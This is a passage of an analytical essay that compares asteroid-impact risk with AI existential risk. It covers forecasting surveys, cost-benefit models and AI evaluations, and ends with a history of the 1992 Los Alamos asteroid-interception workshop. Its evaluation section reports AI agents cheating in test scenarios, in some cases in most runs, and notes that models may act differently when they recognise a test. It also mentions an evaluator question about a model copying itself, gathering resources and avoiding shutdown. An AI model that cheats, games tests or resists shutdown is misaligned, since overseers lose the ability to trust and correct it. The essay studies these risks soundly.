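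The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with the middle half of the group between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of arguing. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely for dates too far off for anyone to prove them wrong.

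The participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the numbers reflect what people thought in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds the experts and the superforecasters about equally accurate overall. More questions will resolve in 2030. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hopes these will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. Given the arithmetic of F and G, even that would be weak evidence about a risk of 0.38% or 3%.

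Later surveys have mostly asked different people different questions. The largest is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) analyzes the answers of the 1,321 people who were asked most directly how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, there were four versions of the question, and the median was 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the survey because researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

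The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates for smaller harms. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster saw a 70% chance.

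*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), a June 2026 study of 272 experts, reported that they judged each of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. The study set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the other surveys, so its results are not necessarily worse than theirs. A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society would have counted. Answers also depend on how a question presents numbers. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% for one version of the question and 1 in 15 million for another, which used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of familiar risks.

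Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the humans. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat an average of what people have written, in which case their similarity would not be evidence about the risk. By contrast, the three groups that tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 came to agree because new measurements arrived.

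### The same forecasters on natural extinction

If AI risk is hard to calculate because the science is lacking, the forecasters who disagreed about AI in the 2022 tournament should have agreed about asteroids. The tournament had no separate question about asteroids, but it had one about extinction from natural causes other than disease, which include asteroids. The forecasters agreed only slightly more on that question than on AI.

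Excluding the few answers of exactly zero, estimates for AI ranged from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, a ratio of 390,000. Between the same percentiles, estimates for natural causes ranged from about 1 in 7 million to 1%, a ratio of 66,000. The forecasters agreed most closely about nuclear war, with a ratio of about 5,600, although no physical model predicts nuclear war. Part of the spread in these estimates must come from the difficulty of putting numbers on very small chances. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged this difficulty in an interview: "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

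Typical estimates show a clearer contrast. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet, and 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) from all natural causes together. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the tournament's AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median for natural extinction as 0.0043%, a little under half of Ord's figure. Their 0.38% for AI is 26 times lower than his 10%. Ord's figures also include disasters that people survive but never recover from, which explains some of both gaps but probably not most of the 26-fold one.

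### Whether new evidence would settle it

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason why the gap might never close. It calls a probability canonical if the available evidence pushes all reasonable observers towards the same narrow estimate. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it. According to the essay, the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because the evidence so far fits the optimists' and pessimists' models equally well.

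The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, in which a person updates the odds they give one model over another by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more probable the first model made the evidence than the second did. Suppose two people are choosing between a dangerous model, in which the chance of catastrophe is 50%, and a safe one, in which it is 1%. One gives the dangerous model a weight of 90%, for an overall risk of about 45%. The other gives it 10%, for a risk of about 6%. A year passes in which AI improves and nothing terrible happens. Both models predicted this, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and neither person's estimate changes.

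Some events could even make the two disagree more. In the essay's example, a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone who already expects people to lose control of AI sees that its abilities are outrunning the means to contain them, and raises their estimate of the risk. Someone else sees a warning that will prompt governments to act in time, and lowers theirs. The essay's two frameworks are loosely modelled on the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an asteroid.

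"Existential catastrophe" also lacks a clear definition. If it means a permanent loss of humanity's potential, no one can ever confirm that one has happened, because people might still recover later. Any workable test will misclassify some possible futures, and two forecasters may well choose different tests. Questions about extinction or the death of 10% of the population avoid this problem, which is a good reason to ask them instead.

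The main argument goes too far, though, in holding that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the original disagreement unresolved. That is false of any model that spreads the danger over time. If a model gives a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year after advanced AI arrives, the chance of a thousand quiet years is about 1 in 23,000, and anyone who lived through them would have to give the model up. Quiet years provide no evidence only if the danger begins at a level of ability that AI has not yet reached. Strong evidence can also bring very different starting estimates close together. If something happened that was a hundred times more likely under the dangerous model than under the safe one, the two people in the example would move to 50% and 46%.

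The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate to find out whether they expected to see such evidence. According to its summary of the project, the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants worked on the subject for 50 to 100 hours and, in Karger's view, understood each other's arguments by the end. They also said how their estimates would change if certain events happened by 2030. The groups started about 25 percentage points apart, and learning whether the most informative of these events had happened could be expected to narrow the gap by about one point.

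That supports the essay. But one of the questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups said this would make them more worried, and the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They expected it to close so little of the gap because they thought it had only a 1% chance of happening. So the disagreement might well narrow a great deal if events surprised the sceptics.

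The groups also agreed more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. The groups disagreed mostly about how soon it might happen. A forecast for a thousand years ahead deserves even less trust than one for 2100, but if they lived in the two incompatible worlds that the essay describes, they would be unlikely to give such similar answers.

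The 2026 panel is further evidence that facts can change people's estimates of the risk. The median expert's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher if progress was rapid by 2030, and everyone will know by then whether it was. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about warning events, which some expected to lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity, much like the optimist in the essay's example.

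The essay ends with a proposal that fits these results. People who disagree should settle in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether each would raise or lower the estimate. The two groups in the institute's project had already done this for the evaluators' question.

### Acting without an agreed number

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor by defending the use of probabilities for unique events. She mainly argues that everyone makes forecasts anyway, since calling a risk "negligible" is also a prediction, only a vaguer one. In December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. This shows that a number can reflect new information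 better than an argument can. The example gives little support to forecasts of AI risk, because countries have invaded each other many times and this question was settled within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for politics.

Hickman also argues that putting numbers on the risk shows where people differ. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at 1 in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Another puts the risk at 10% and thinks the attack is 80% likely. If the attack happens, the first person should change their estimate a lot and the second hardly at all. Hickman has the first person's estimate rise to 1 in 1,000, which is too high, because someone who gave the attack a 1% chance can raise the estimate at most a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000. The error is small, and nobody could have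 found it if both people had just said "unlikely".

Her argument most relevant to asteroids is about priorities. When a government divides its money among asteroids, climate change, AI and much else, rough arguments that one danger may be large are more useful than a solid calculation showing that another is tiny.

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody knows that it is small. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that they themselves confidently claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They also have a rough scale in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own estimate of 15% as techno-optimism, they replied that an optimist's number would be about a thousand times lower, or about 0.015%. Their burden-of-proof argument is better than any claim that the risk is small. A state that limits what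 people may do owes them a reason they can examine, and experts' feeling that the risk is 10% isn't such a reason.

The asteroid search began without an agreed estimate of the risk. In the early 1990s, the impact energy needed to cause a global catastrophe was still uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. This didn't matter much, because the House had asked for a study and the resulting plan was cheap. If the risk had turned out to be at the bottom of the range, the country would have wasted the price of some telescopes.

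Cheap measures against AI risk don't require an agreed estimate of its probability either. Even the superforecasters, who were less worried than the experts in 2022, thought AI was about 90 times as likely as natural causes to wipe out humanity by 2100. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

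For expensive measures, the disagreement about the risk can change whether they are worth their cost. Using Carl Shulman's figure of $1,300 trillion for the lives of all Americans, a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk of extinction would be worth about $49 billion to the United States on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and $390 billion on the AI experts' estimate of 3%. A programme costing $10 billion would therefore be worth its cost on either estimate. Removing the whole risk would be worth about $5 trillion on the superforecasters' estimate and $39 trillion on the experts', so a halt to AI development that did this for $10 trillion would be worth its cost only on the experts' estimate.

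## What it costs to look for the danger: telescope surveys and AI evaluations

The search for asteroids was cheap enough to begin without an agreed estimate of the risk, but its cost has risen steeply as it moved from asteroids that could cause a global famine to smaller ones that could destroy a city. People who test AI models also look for danger before it does harm, but a good test result goes out of date much faster than an entry in an asteroid catalogue.

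### How a search lowers a risk

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night so that a computer can pick out anything that moves against the stars. Pan-STARRS, a pair of 1.8 m telescopes in Hawaii, takes four 45-second exposures at 20-minute intervals, according to Landis and colleagues, and sends the positions of possible asteroids to the Minor Planet Center. It then moves on, and other observers have to find each object again on later nights, because positions from a single night fit a wide range of orbits. In 2002 amateur astronomers did most of this follow-up work, according to a hearing summary in the House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005).

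For nearly every asteroid, these later observations rule out an impact. Newberry, using Ord's figures, puts the chance that an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide would hit Earth in a given century at about 1 in 5,000 before the search. By 2021, the chance for the next hundred years was about 1 in 120,000. This is close to what we would expect, since astronomers had tracked more than 95% of the asteroids at least 1 km across. If none of those will hit, the remaining risk is at most 5% of 1 in 5,000, or 1 in 100,000.

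Searching for asteroids doesn't change their paths, so it saves lives only if it finds one that will hit Earth and somebody can act on the warning. NASA's 1992 Spaceguard report put the chance that a large asteroid threatens Earth in the next century or two at less than 1%, and expected several decades of warning if one did.

Cataloguing works only for objects that come back often. A long-period comet may be making its first visit to the inner solar system, so astronomers have to catch each one on its way in. The workshop's simulations suggested that the proposed telescopes would spot only 35% of the Earth-crossing ones over 1 km with at least three months' warning, and that searching the entire dark sky would raise this to 77%. Because of these comets, the 1992 report recommended continuing the search even after the asteroid catalogue was nearly complete, though Chapman later estimated that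 comets were a very small part of the total risk.

### The 1992 plan and what NASA did instead

In 1992 astronomers were discovering a few near-Earth asteroids a month, and at that rate listing nearly all the large ones would have taken several centuries. The workshop whose report Morrison edited proposed to find up to a thousand objects a month, most of them smaller than 1 km. Six new telescopes with 2.5 m mirrors would cover 6,000 square degrees a month, about a seventh of the whole sky. In a simulation, the survey found 91% of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 1 km in 25 years. The workshop expected the network to halve the risk of an unexpected large impact within ten years, before the survey was complete.

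The report's itemized costs were modest. Each telescope and its building would cost $6 million, plus $1 million for light detectors and $1 million for computers. Six of these come to $48 million, and a coordinating centre would add $2 million. The running costs are less clear. One passage of NASA's report gives $8 million to $10 million a year, while the conclusions give $10 million to $15 million, the figure later histories repeat. The separate items add up to $13 million to $16 million: $1.5 million to $2 million for each of six sites, $2 million for the centre and $2 million for follow-up observations. Workshop participants hoped that other countries would pay more than half. Their proposed budget for NASA peaked at $8 million a year and totalled $47 million over eight years.

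The telescopes that NASA used after 1998 were smaller and mostly second-hand. MIT ran a survey called LINEAR on two 1 m telescopes in New Mexico, and another survey borrowed an Air Force telescope on Maui. A third, in Arizona, used a 0.6 m telescope that had belonged to Ohio Wesleyan University. Congress provided $3.5 million a year in 2001 and 2002, according to the *House Science Committee Hearing Charter* (2002), reprinted by SpaceRef.

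This worked better than expected. By October 2002 the surveys had found more than 600 of the large asteroids, and Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told the House that they were ahead of schedule. They reached 90% at the end of 2010, twelve years after Congress set the goal. In the 1992 simulation, finding almost the same share took 25 years. The 1992 network would also have found more comets and far more small asteroids, but the United States got the main thing it wanted for a fraction of the planned price.

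Completeness also rises when astronomers lower their estimate of the total. The 1992 report assumed about 2,000 asteroids over 1 km, but by 2002 astronomers had cut the estimate to about 1,000. That made the 600 they had found 60% of the total instead of 30%. Astronomers have good evidence for the lower estimate, but half of the 60% came from revising the total.

### Asteroids of 140 m and more

At the 2002 hearing, Morrison said the next step should be to look for asteroids that could kill millions of people. Weiler thought it was too early to set a new goal, and said a space agency should not do the work if it required telescopes on the ground. The House Committee on Science went ahead anyway. Its 2005 bill required NASA to find objects at least 100 m across, and the committee wanted 90% of them found within 15 years. The bill authorized $20 million a year for two years. The final law raised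 the minimum size to 140 m and kept the deadline.

NASA's 1992 report had given a much less hopeful forecast for small asteroids. The six telescopes were expected to track about 10% of those over 100 m in 25 years and about 40% in a century. Telescopes and detectors have improved greatly since then, but 20 years after the 2005 goal was set, astronomers had found only 44% of the estimated number of objects of at least 140 m, according to *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*, from the news site SpacePolicyOnline. Even if all of those discoveries had come after 2005, the same pace would not bring the total to the goal of 90% until the mid-2040s.

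These asteroids are small, and many are as dark as coal, so they reflect little sunlight. Telescopes on the ground also cannot look towards the Sun. In March 2002 an asteroid passed Earth at about the distance of the Moon, and astronomers discovered it four days later, when it had moved out of the Sun's glare. Some asteroids orbit so nearly in step with Earth that decades pass between close approaches.

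NASA's space telescope NEO Surveyor should get around most of this. Its 50 cm mirror will collect the infrared light that dark asteroids give off as heat, and it will work from a point between Earth and the Sun. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, puts the mission's total cost at $1,595.1 million and its committed launch date at June 2028, though NASA is aiming for September 2027 at the earliest. The project is within its budget, but GAO reports that it has had too little money in reserve. It brought $35 million forward from 2026 to 2025, and detector faults and delays at a test facility have used up some of the spare time in its schedule. Engineers have also found that they may need three observations of an object, not two, to track its orbit well enough.

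NEO Surveyor is meant to characterize at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids of 140 m or more in five years. Reaching 90% will require help from the ground, mainly from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025. At the 2002 hearing, astronomers said the future Rubin telescope, then under an earlier name, would be able to map the visible sky every week and find 90% of near-Earth objects down to 300 m. Its mirror collects as much light as a complete disc 6.5 m across, so it sees much fainter objects than the older surveys. Because it also serves the rest of astronomy, planetary defense does not have to justify the telescope's whole cost. If the two finish within a decade of NEO Surveyor's launch, the time Landis and colleagues allowed, they will reach 90% in the late 2030s, almost twenty years after the legal deadline.

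The search for asteroids that could cause a global famine was very cheap. It costs much more to search for those that could destroy a city or a region, although they contribute much less to the average death toll. NEO Surveyor alone costs about 30 times as much as all the equipment in the 1992 plan, before adjusting for inflation.

### Whether the search was worth its price

In the 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the judge Richard Posner offered a rule of thumb, which Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, summarizes: spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. The rule needs one more factor, because it assumes that the money removes the whole risk. A telescope cannot do that. Newberry includes the missing factor, in an update of a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny:

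cost per life saved = cost / (P × D × A)

Newberry puts the chance of an impact in the next century at 1 in 5,000. Following the Spaceguard report's assumption about famine, Newberry takes the death toll as a quarter of a world population of 7.5 billion, or 1.9 billion people. Newberry also assumes a 1 in 20 chance that finding the asteroid in advance would prevent those deaths, which is a placeholder because nobody had ever deflected an asteroid. Multiplying the three numbers gives 19,000 lives saved on average. The search had cost about $600 million, or about $31,600 per life saved. US agencies were then willing to spend about $9 million to save a life.

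The result holds under almost any change in the guesses. A could be as low as 1 in 5,700 before the price per life reached $9 million. Counting only American lives, as a strict budget office might, multiplies the price by 22, to about $700,000. The $600 million is probably too high for this purpose, since it includes a lot of spending on smaller asteroids after most of the large ones had been found. A 2013 estimate put the total at around $70 million, although Newberry warns that it may leave out some costs. With that figure, the price falls to about $3,700 per life, close to what the best charities spend to save one.

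The case for continuing the search is weaker. Newberry assumes that finding the remaining large asteroids would cost another $1.2 billion, and that the 1 in 120,000 risk they pose amounts to 16,000 expected deaths. That works out to about $75,000 a life, but it leaves out A by treating every asteroid found as one stopped. If A is 1 in 20, as before, the cost is $1.5 million a life, which is still reasonable for a US agency but no longer astonishingly low.

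### What economists would spend on AI risk

Newberry worked out whether a particular programme had been worth its known cost. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks more broadly, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), what share of its income a country should give up to reduce the risk from AI, without saying what the money would buy. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies now use as the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. He adds that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

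His model then has to say how fast money reduces the risk. In slightly simplified notation, it assumes

risk left = R × [(1 − m) + m × (1 − e)^G]

R is the risk if nobody spends anything, m is the share of it that money could ever remove, and G is total spending, measured in years of national output (GDP). The effectiveness, e, is the fraction of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline has a one-time risk of 1% at the end of ten years and sets both m and e at one half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable half and leaves a risk of 0.67%. The answer moves a lot with the assumptions:

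| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones also drew the values at random 10 million times, with R anywhere between 0 and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the draws and zero in a third of them. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, arrives at an even larger sum by comparing a risky future with one in which spending has made AI safe. They find that even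 at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever.

In some draws, the best amount to spend in the model is zero. With Jones's other baseline values, this happens whenever the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, or about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly, so the model's best amount on that estimate is zero. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, which raises the model's best amount to roughly 5% of GDP a year, or more than $1.5 trillion.

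Under the model, the best amount to spend on the asteroid search would also have been zero. A 1 in 5,000 chance per century is 0.002% per decade, about a hundredth of what it takes to justify the first dollar. Yet the search was a bargain, because telescopes remove far more risk per dollar than the spending Jones has in mind. Newberry credits a $600 million search with removing a twentieth of the risk. In Jones's baseline, the same $600 million removes less than a hundred-thousandth of it. Nobody knows which figure is closer for AI. The astronomers of 1992 could simulate how much of the danger a given telescope would find in a given number of years. No such estimate exists for AI safety research, so Jones draws e at random between 0 and 99%.

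In a published reply, *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier uses asteroids to ask whether governments behave as Jones's calculation implies they should. She takes the yearly chance of an asteroid fatal to all or much of the United States as 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's planetary defense work has halved it. Over ten years that saves about 4,100 American lives on average, for a cost she generously puts at $3 billion, or about $750,000 per life. If the country valued each life at the $7.5 million that Jones's calculation implies, it should have spent much more on planetary defense. Chevalier concludes that Jones's figures may be right about what governments ought to spend but still be of little use in predicting what they will spend.

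The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The 2.4 in a million includes city-destroying asteroids that land in the United States, and the calculation counts each one as killing the entire population. If the calculation counted only impacts that might bring down civilization, and assumed that these kill a quarter of Americans, the same $3 billion would save about 600 lives at $5 million each, which is not far below the official value. The older search for large asteroids is better evidence for Chevalier's point, because it cost so little per life saved and Congress still took years to fund it properly.

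Chevalier's other objections do not depend on this arithmetic. Unlike a vaccine, which protects mainly the people who pay for it, preventing an extinction protects everyone, so each government has a reason to wait for another to pay. By Chevalier's estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, and other countries spend almost nothing. A country could also race ahead on AI while others restrain themselves, which would be worse than waiting. Voters also find it hard to tell whether a government is spending enough when the probability of extinction is a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey, 9% of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense, and 60% wanted it to be a top priority. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the US government was keeping its asteroid budget while cutting its spending on AI risk.

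*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like Jones's assume an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what it would gain by harming or helping them. This is a fair criticism of R, but it doesn't help anyone choose a value for it. What the system would gain depends on what it wanted, which nobody can observe in advance.

### What AI evaluations measure

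Evaluators cannot put a number on R either, but they can measure things that bear on it. Some evaluations measure what a model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

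Though not dangerous in itself, a long time horizon matters because a system that can work alone for days could also do a lot of damage alone, and because a model that can do AI research could speed up the arrival of stronger models.

Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it toward a particular behavior. The security company Gray Swan runs AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. In December 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The figure was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating in a test scenario is far less serious than trying to take control of anything, but people would like to know about it before they give a system real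 work. The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance.

AI tests like these cost far less than a telescope, which would have cost $8 million under the 1992 Spaceguard plan. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to run, to see whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and another achieved 2%.

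The main expense in AI evaluation is paying skilled people to do each task, which is how evaluators find out how long it takes. If that costs $100 an hour, a 27-hour task costs $2,700 per attempt, and a set of 100 such tasks with three attempts each costs $810,000. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a set hard enough for next year's models will cost ten times as much. Even so, the budget of NEO Surveyor would pay for almost two thousand sets at this year's price. Money does not currently limit AI testing, but evaluators also need access to the models, which some now get by working inside the companies, and they need to know what to test for.

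### A clean catalogue and a clean test

Astronomers can finish looking for large asteroids because there are about a thousand of them and the number hardly changes in a human lifetime. AI companies, however, keep making new models, and a result for one is weak evidence about the next, even from the same company. The Gray Swan figures for Google's two models differ by a factor of almost eight. Nobody can give a completeness figure for AI either, since that would require an estimate of how many dangerous abilities and habits there are to find.

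Observing an asteroid does not change its orbit, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

A good result from an AI evaluation also covers less than one from an asteroid survey. Astronomers can rule out an impact by a particular asteroid for the next century. An evaluator who runs one scenario 1,000 times and never sees the model cheat can't rule out cheating even in that scenario. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 clean runs would still happen by luck about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If people then use the model a million times a day in similar situations, up to 3,000 cases of cheating a day would be consistent with the clean test. Running more tests lowers this limit in proportion, but only for situations like the ones tested. New tools or an unusual request can put the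 model in a situation that nobody tested.

Long-period comets are a closer match for new AI models than asteroids are. Astronomers cannot list these comets in advance and must detect each one as it arrives, with a few months to act, so the search never ends. The 1992 report acknowledged this and still concluded that the search was worth paying for.

AI tests, like telescope surveys, can be worth the money without ruling out every danger, as long as they sometimes find a real one while there is time to act. Testing has already shown that some models cheat in more than half of their runs, and their makers and customers can act on that now. Test results can also change how people judge the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one finding by an independent evaluator would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the risk tenfold.

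Newberry's formula gives a rough estimate of how much is worth spending on testing. Suppose governments spent $1 billion a year until 2100, about $75 billion in all, and this removed a thousandth of the risk of extinction. Using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and a population of 8 billion, the tests would save about 30,000 lives on average, at $2.5 million each. That is well within what US agencies pay to save a life. If the United States paid the whole bill and counted only its own citizens, the price would be about $58 million a life, which is far too much. Using the experts' estimate of 3%, it would be about $7 million, which is acceptable. As with asteroids, a programme is easiest to justify when several countries share it.

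The thousandth, like Newberry's 1 in 20, is a guess, and it depends on what people do with the results. In 1992, astronomers who found an asteroid heading for Earth would have had no tested way to stop it. A company that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can withhold the model, though it gives up the sales.

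## Who gains from the hazard: asteroids, weapons laboratories and AI companies

Finding asteroids doesn't cost any industry money, so no industry ever organized against Spaceguard. But some people hoped to gain from the hazard, since a threat from space is a reason to buy telescopes, spacecraft and bombs.

### Weapons designers at Los Alamos

Congress had asked NASA for two studies, one on finding asteroids, which Morrison led, and one on stopping them. John Rather of NASA headquarters held the workshop for the second study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where physicists had designed the first atomic bombs. It met from January 14 to 16, 1992, about three weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. The workshop dates come from the title page of *Interception of Comets and Asteroids on Collision Course with Earth* (1992), by Solem, a physicist at the laboratory.

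The weapons laboratories needed new work, and asteroids were one idea among many. In Los Alamos Science's *Taking on the Future* (1993), staff talked about budget cuts and new limits on nuclear testing, and one wanted to turn the laboratory's technologies "in new directions". The Christian Science Monitor's *Can the Scientists of War Turn to Peace?* describes laboratories offering to design an energy-efficient transport system and to clean up the nuclear waste their own inventions had produced.

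Morrison (2003) gives the fullest account of the workshop. He published his notes after the death of Edward Teller, a leading inventor of the hydrogen bomb who had also campaigned for the missile defence programme known as Star Wars. Many of the people invited were Rather's former colleagues from Los Alamos and from Livermore, the other main weapons laboratory. Rather added a few astronomers at the last minute and kept journalists out.

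The meeting began with a 1990 report by Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé at Livermore. Wood's group estimated that about once a year an object at least 4 m wide gets through the atmosphere and explodes, and that these impacts kill hundreds of people a year on average. Sawyer (1992), a Washington Post reporter, noted in *Holy asteroid who's got the space blaster* that there was no record of a space rock killing anyone. In the first session, Morrison and Eugene Shoemaker explained that 4 m objects break up high in the atmosphere. Nobody asked them a question, and most of the weapons scientists then described ways to shoot down objects of that size just before they hit.

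Wood's error mattered because it changed what kind of defense seemed necessary. Telescopes can find a 1 km asteroid decades ahead, so nobody needs a weapon until one turns up on a collision course. A 4 m object can't be seen until the last few days before impact, so the only defense would be an interceptor waiting on a launch pad, much like the missile defenses that Livermore had been designing. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that 4 m is about the size of a ballistic missile.

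According to Morrison's notes, Teller suggested using a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed against large asteroids. Nadis (2015), in *How to Stop a Killer Asteroid*, gives the figure as 10,000 times. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons, so even at the lower figure, Teller's bomb would have released as much energy as an impact that Morrison's group thought could kill a quarter of humanity.

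Morrison led the other workshop, so he was not a neutral witness, but other accounts also describe a quarrel. Time's *Look Out* calls the meeting "tumultuous" and reports that some participants leaked to the press an accusation that Star Wars scientists were using asteroids to save their jobs. Rather told Sawyer that talk of a plot by weapons scientists was "preposterous". Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who oversaw the final report, thought the critics disliked large amounts of energy so much that they preferred to ignore the problem. Some critics campaigned through the summer of 1992 to keep any mention of a nuclear defense out of the report. After astronomers briefly warned that comet Swift-Tuttle might hit Earth in 2126, the two sides compromised, and NASA released the report in November.

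Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, were not surprised that nuclear deflection appealed to parts of the defense establishment when budgets were falling. They complained that nobody at Los Alamos had clearly said the technology might be dangerous, since a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Teller's own views are harder to explain by self-interest. He accepted within a few months that small objects were harmless, and by January 1993 he supported a survey with ordinary ground-based telescopes. He also wanted open decisions by elected governments and an end to secrecy. But he never stopped wanting to test weapons on real asteroids, although his reasons changed. In 1995 he told a meeting at Livermore that he would first slice up passing asteroids with tungsten knives and then use nuclear explosives. The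 Los Angeles Times article *Impact on Jupiter Has Few Reverberations* reports that Wood, at the same meeting, proposed destroying asteroids up to 200 m wide with very fast projectiles.

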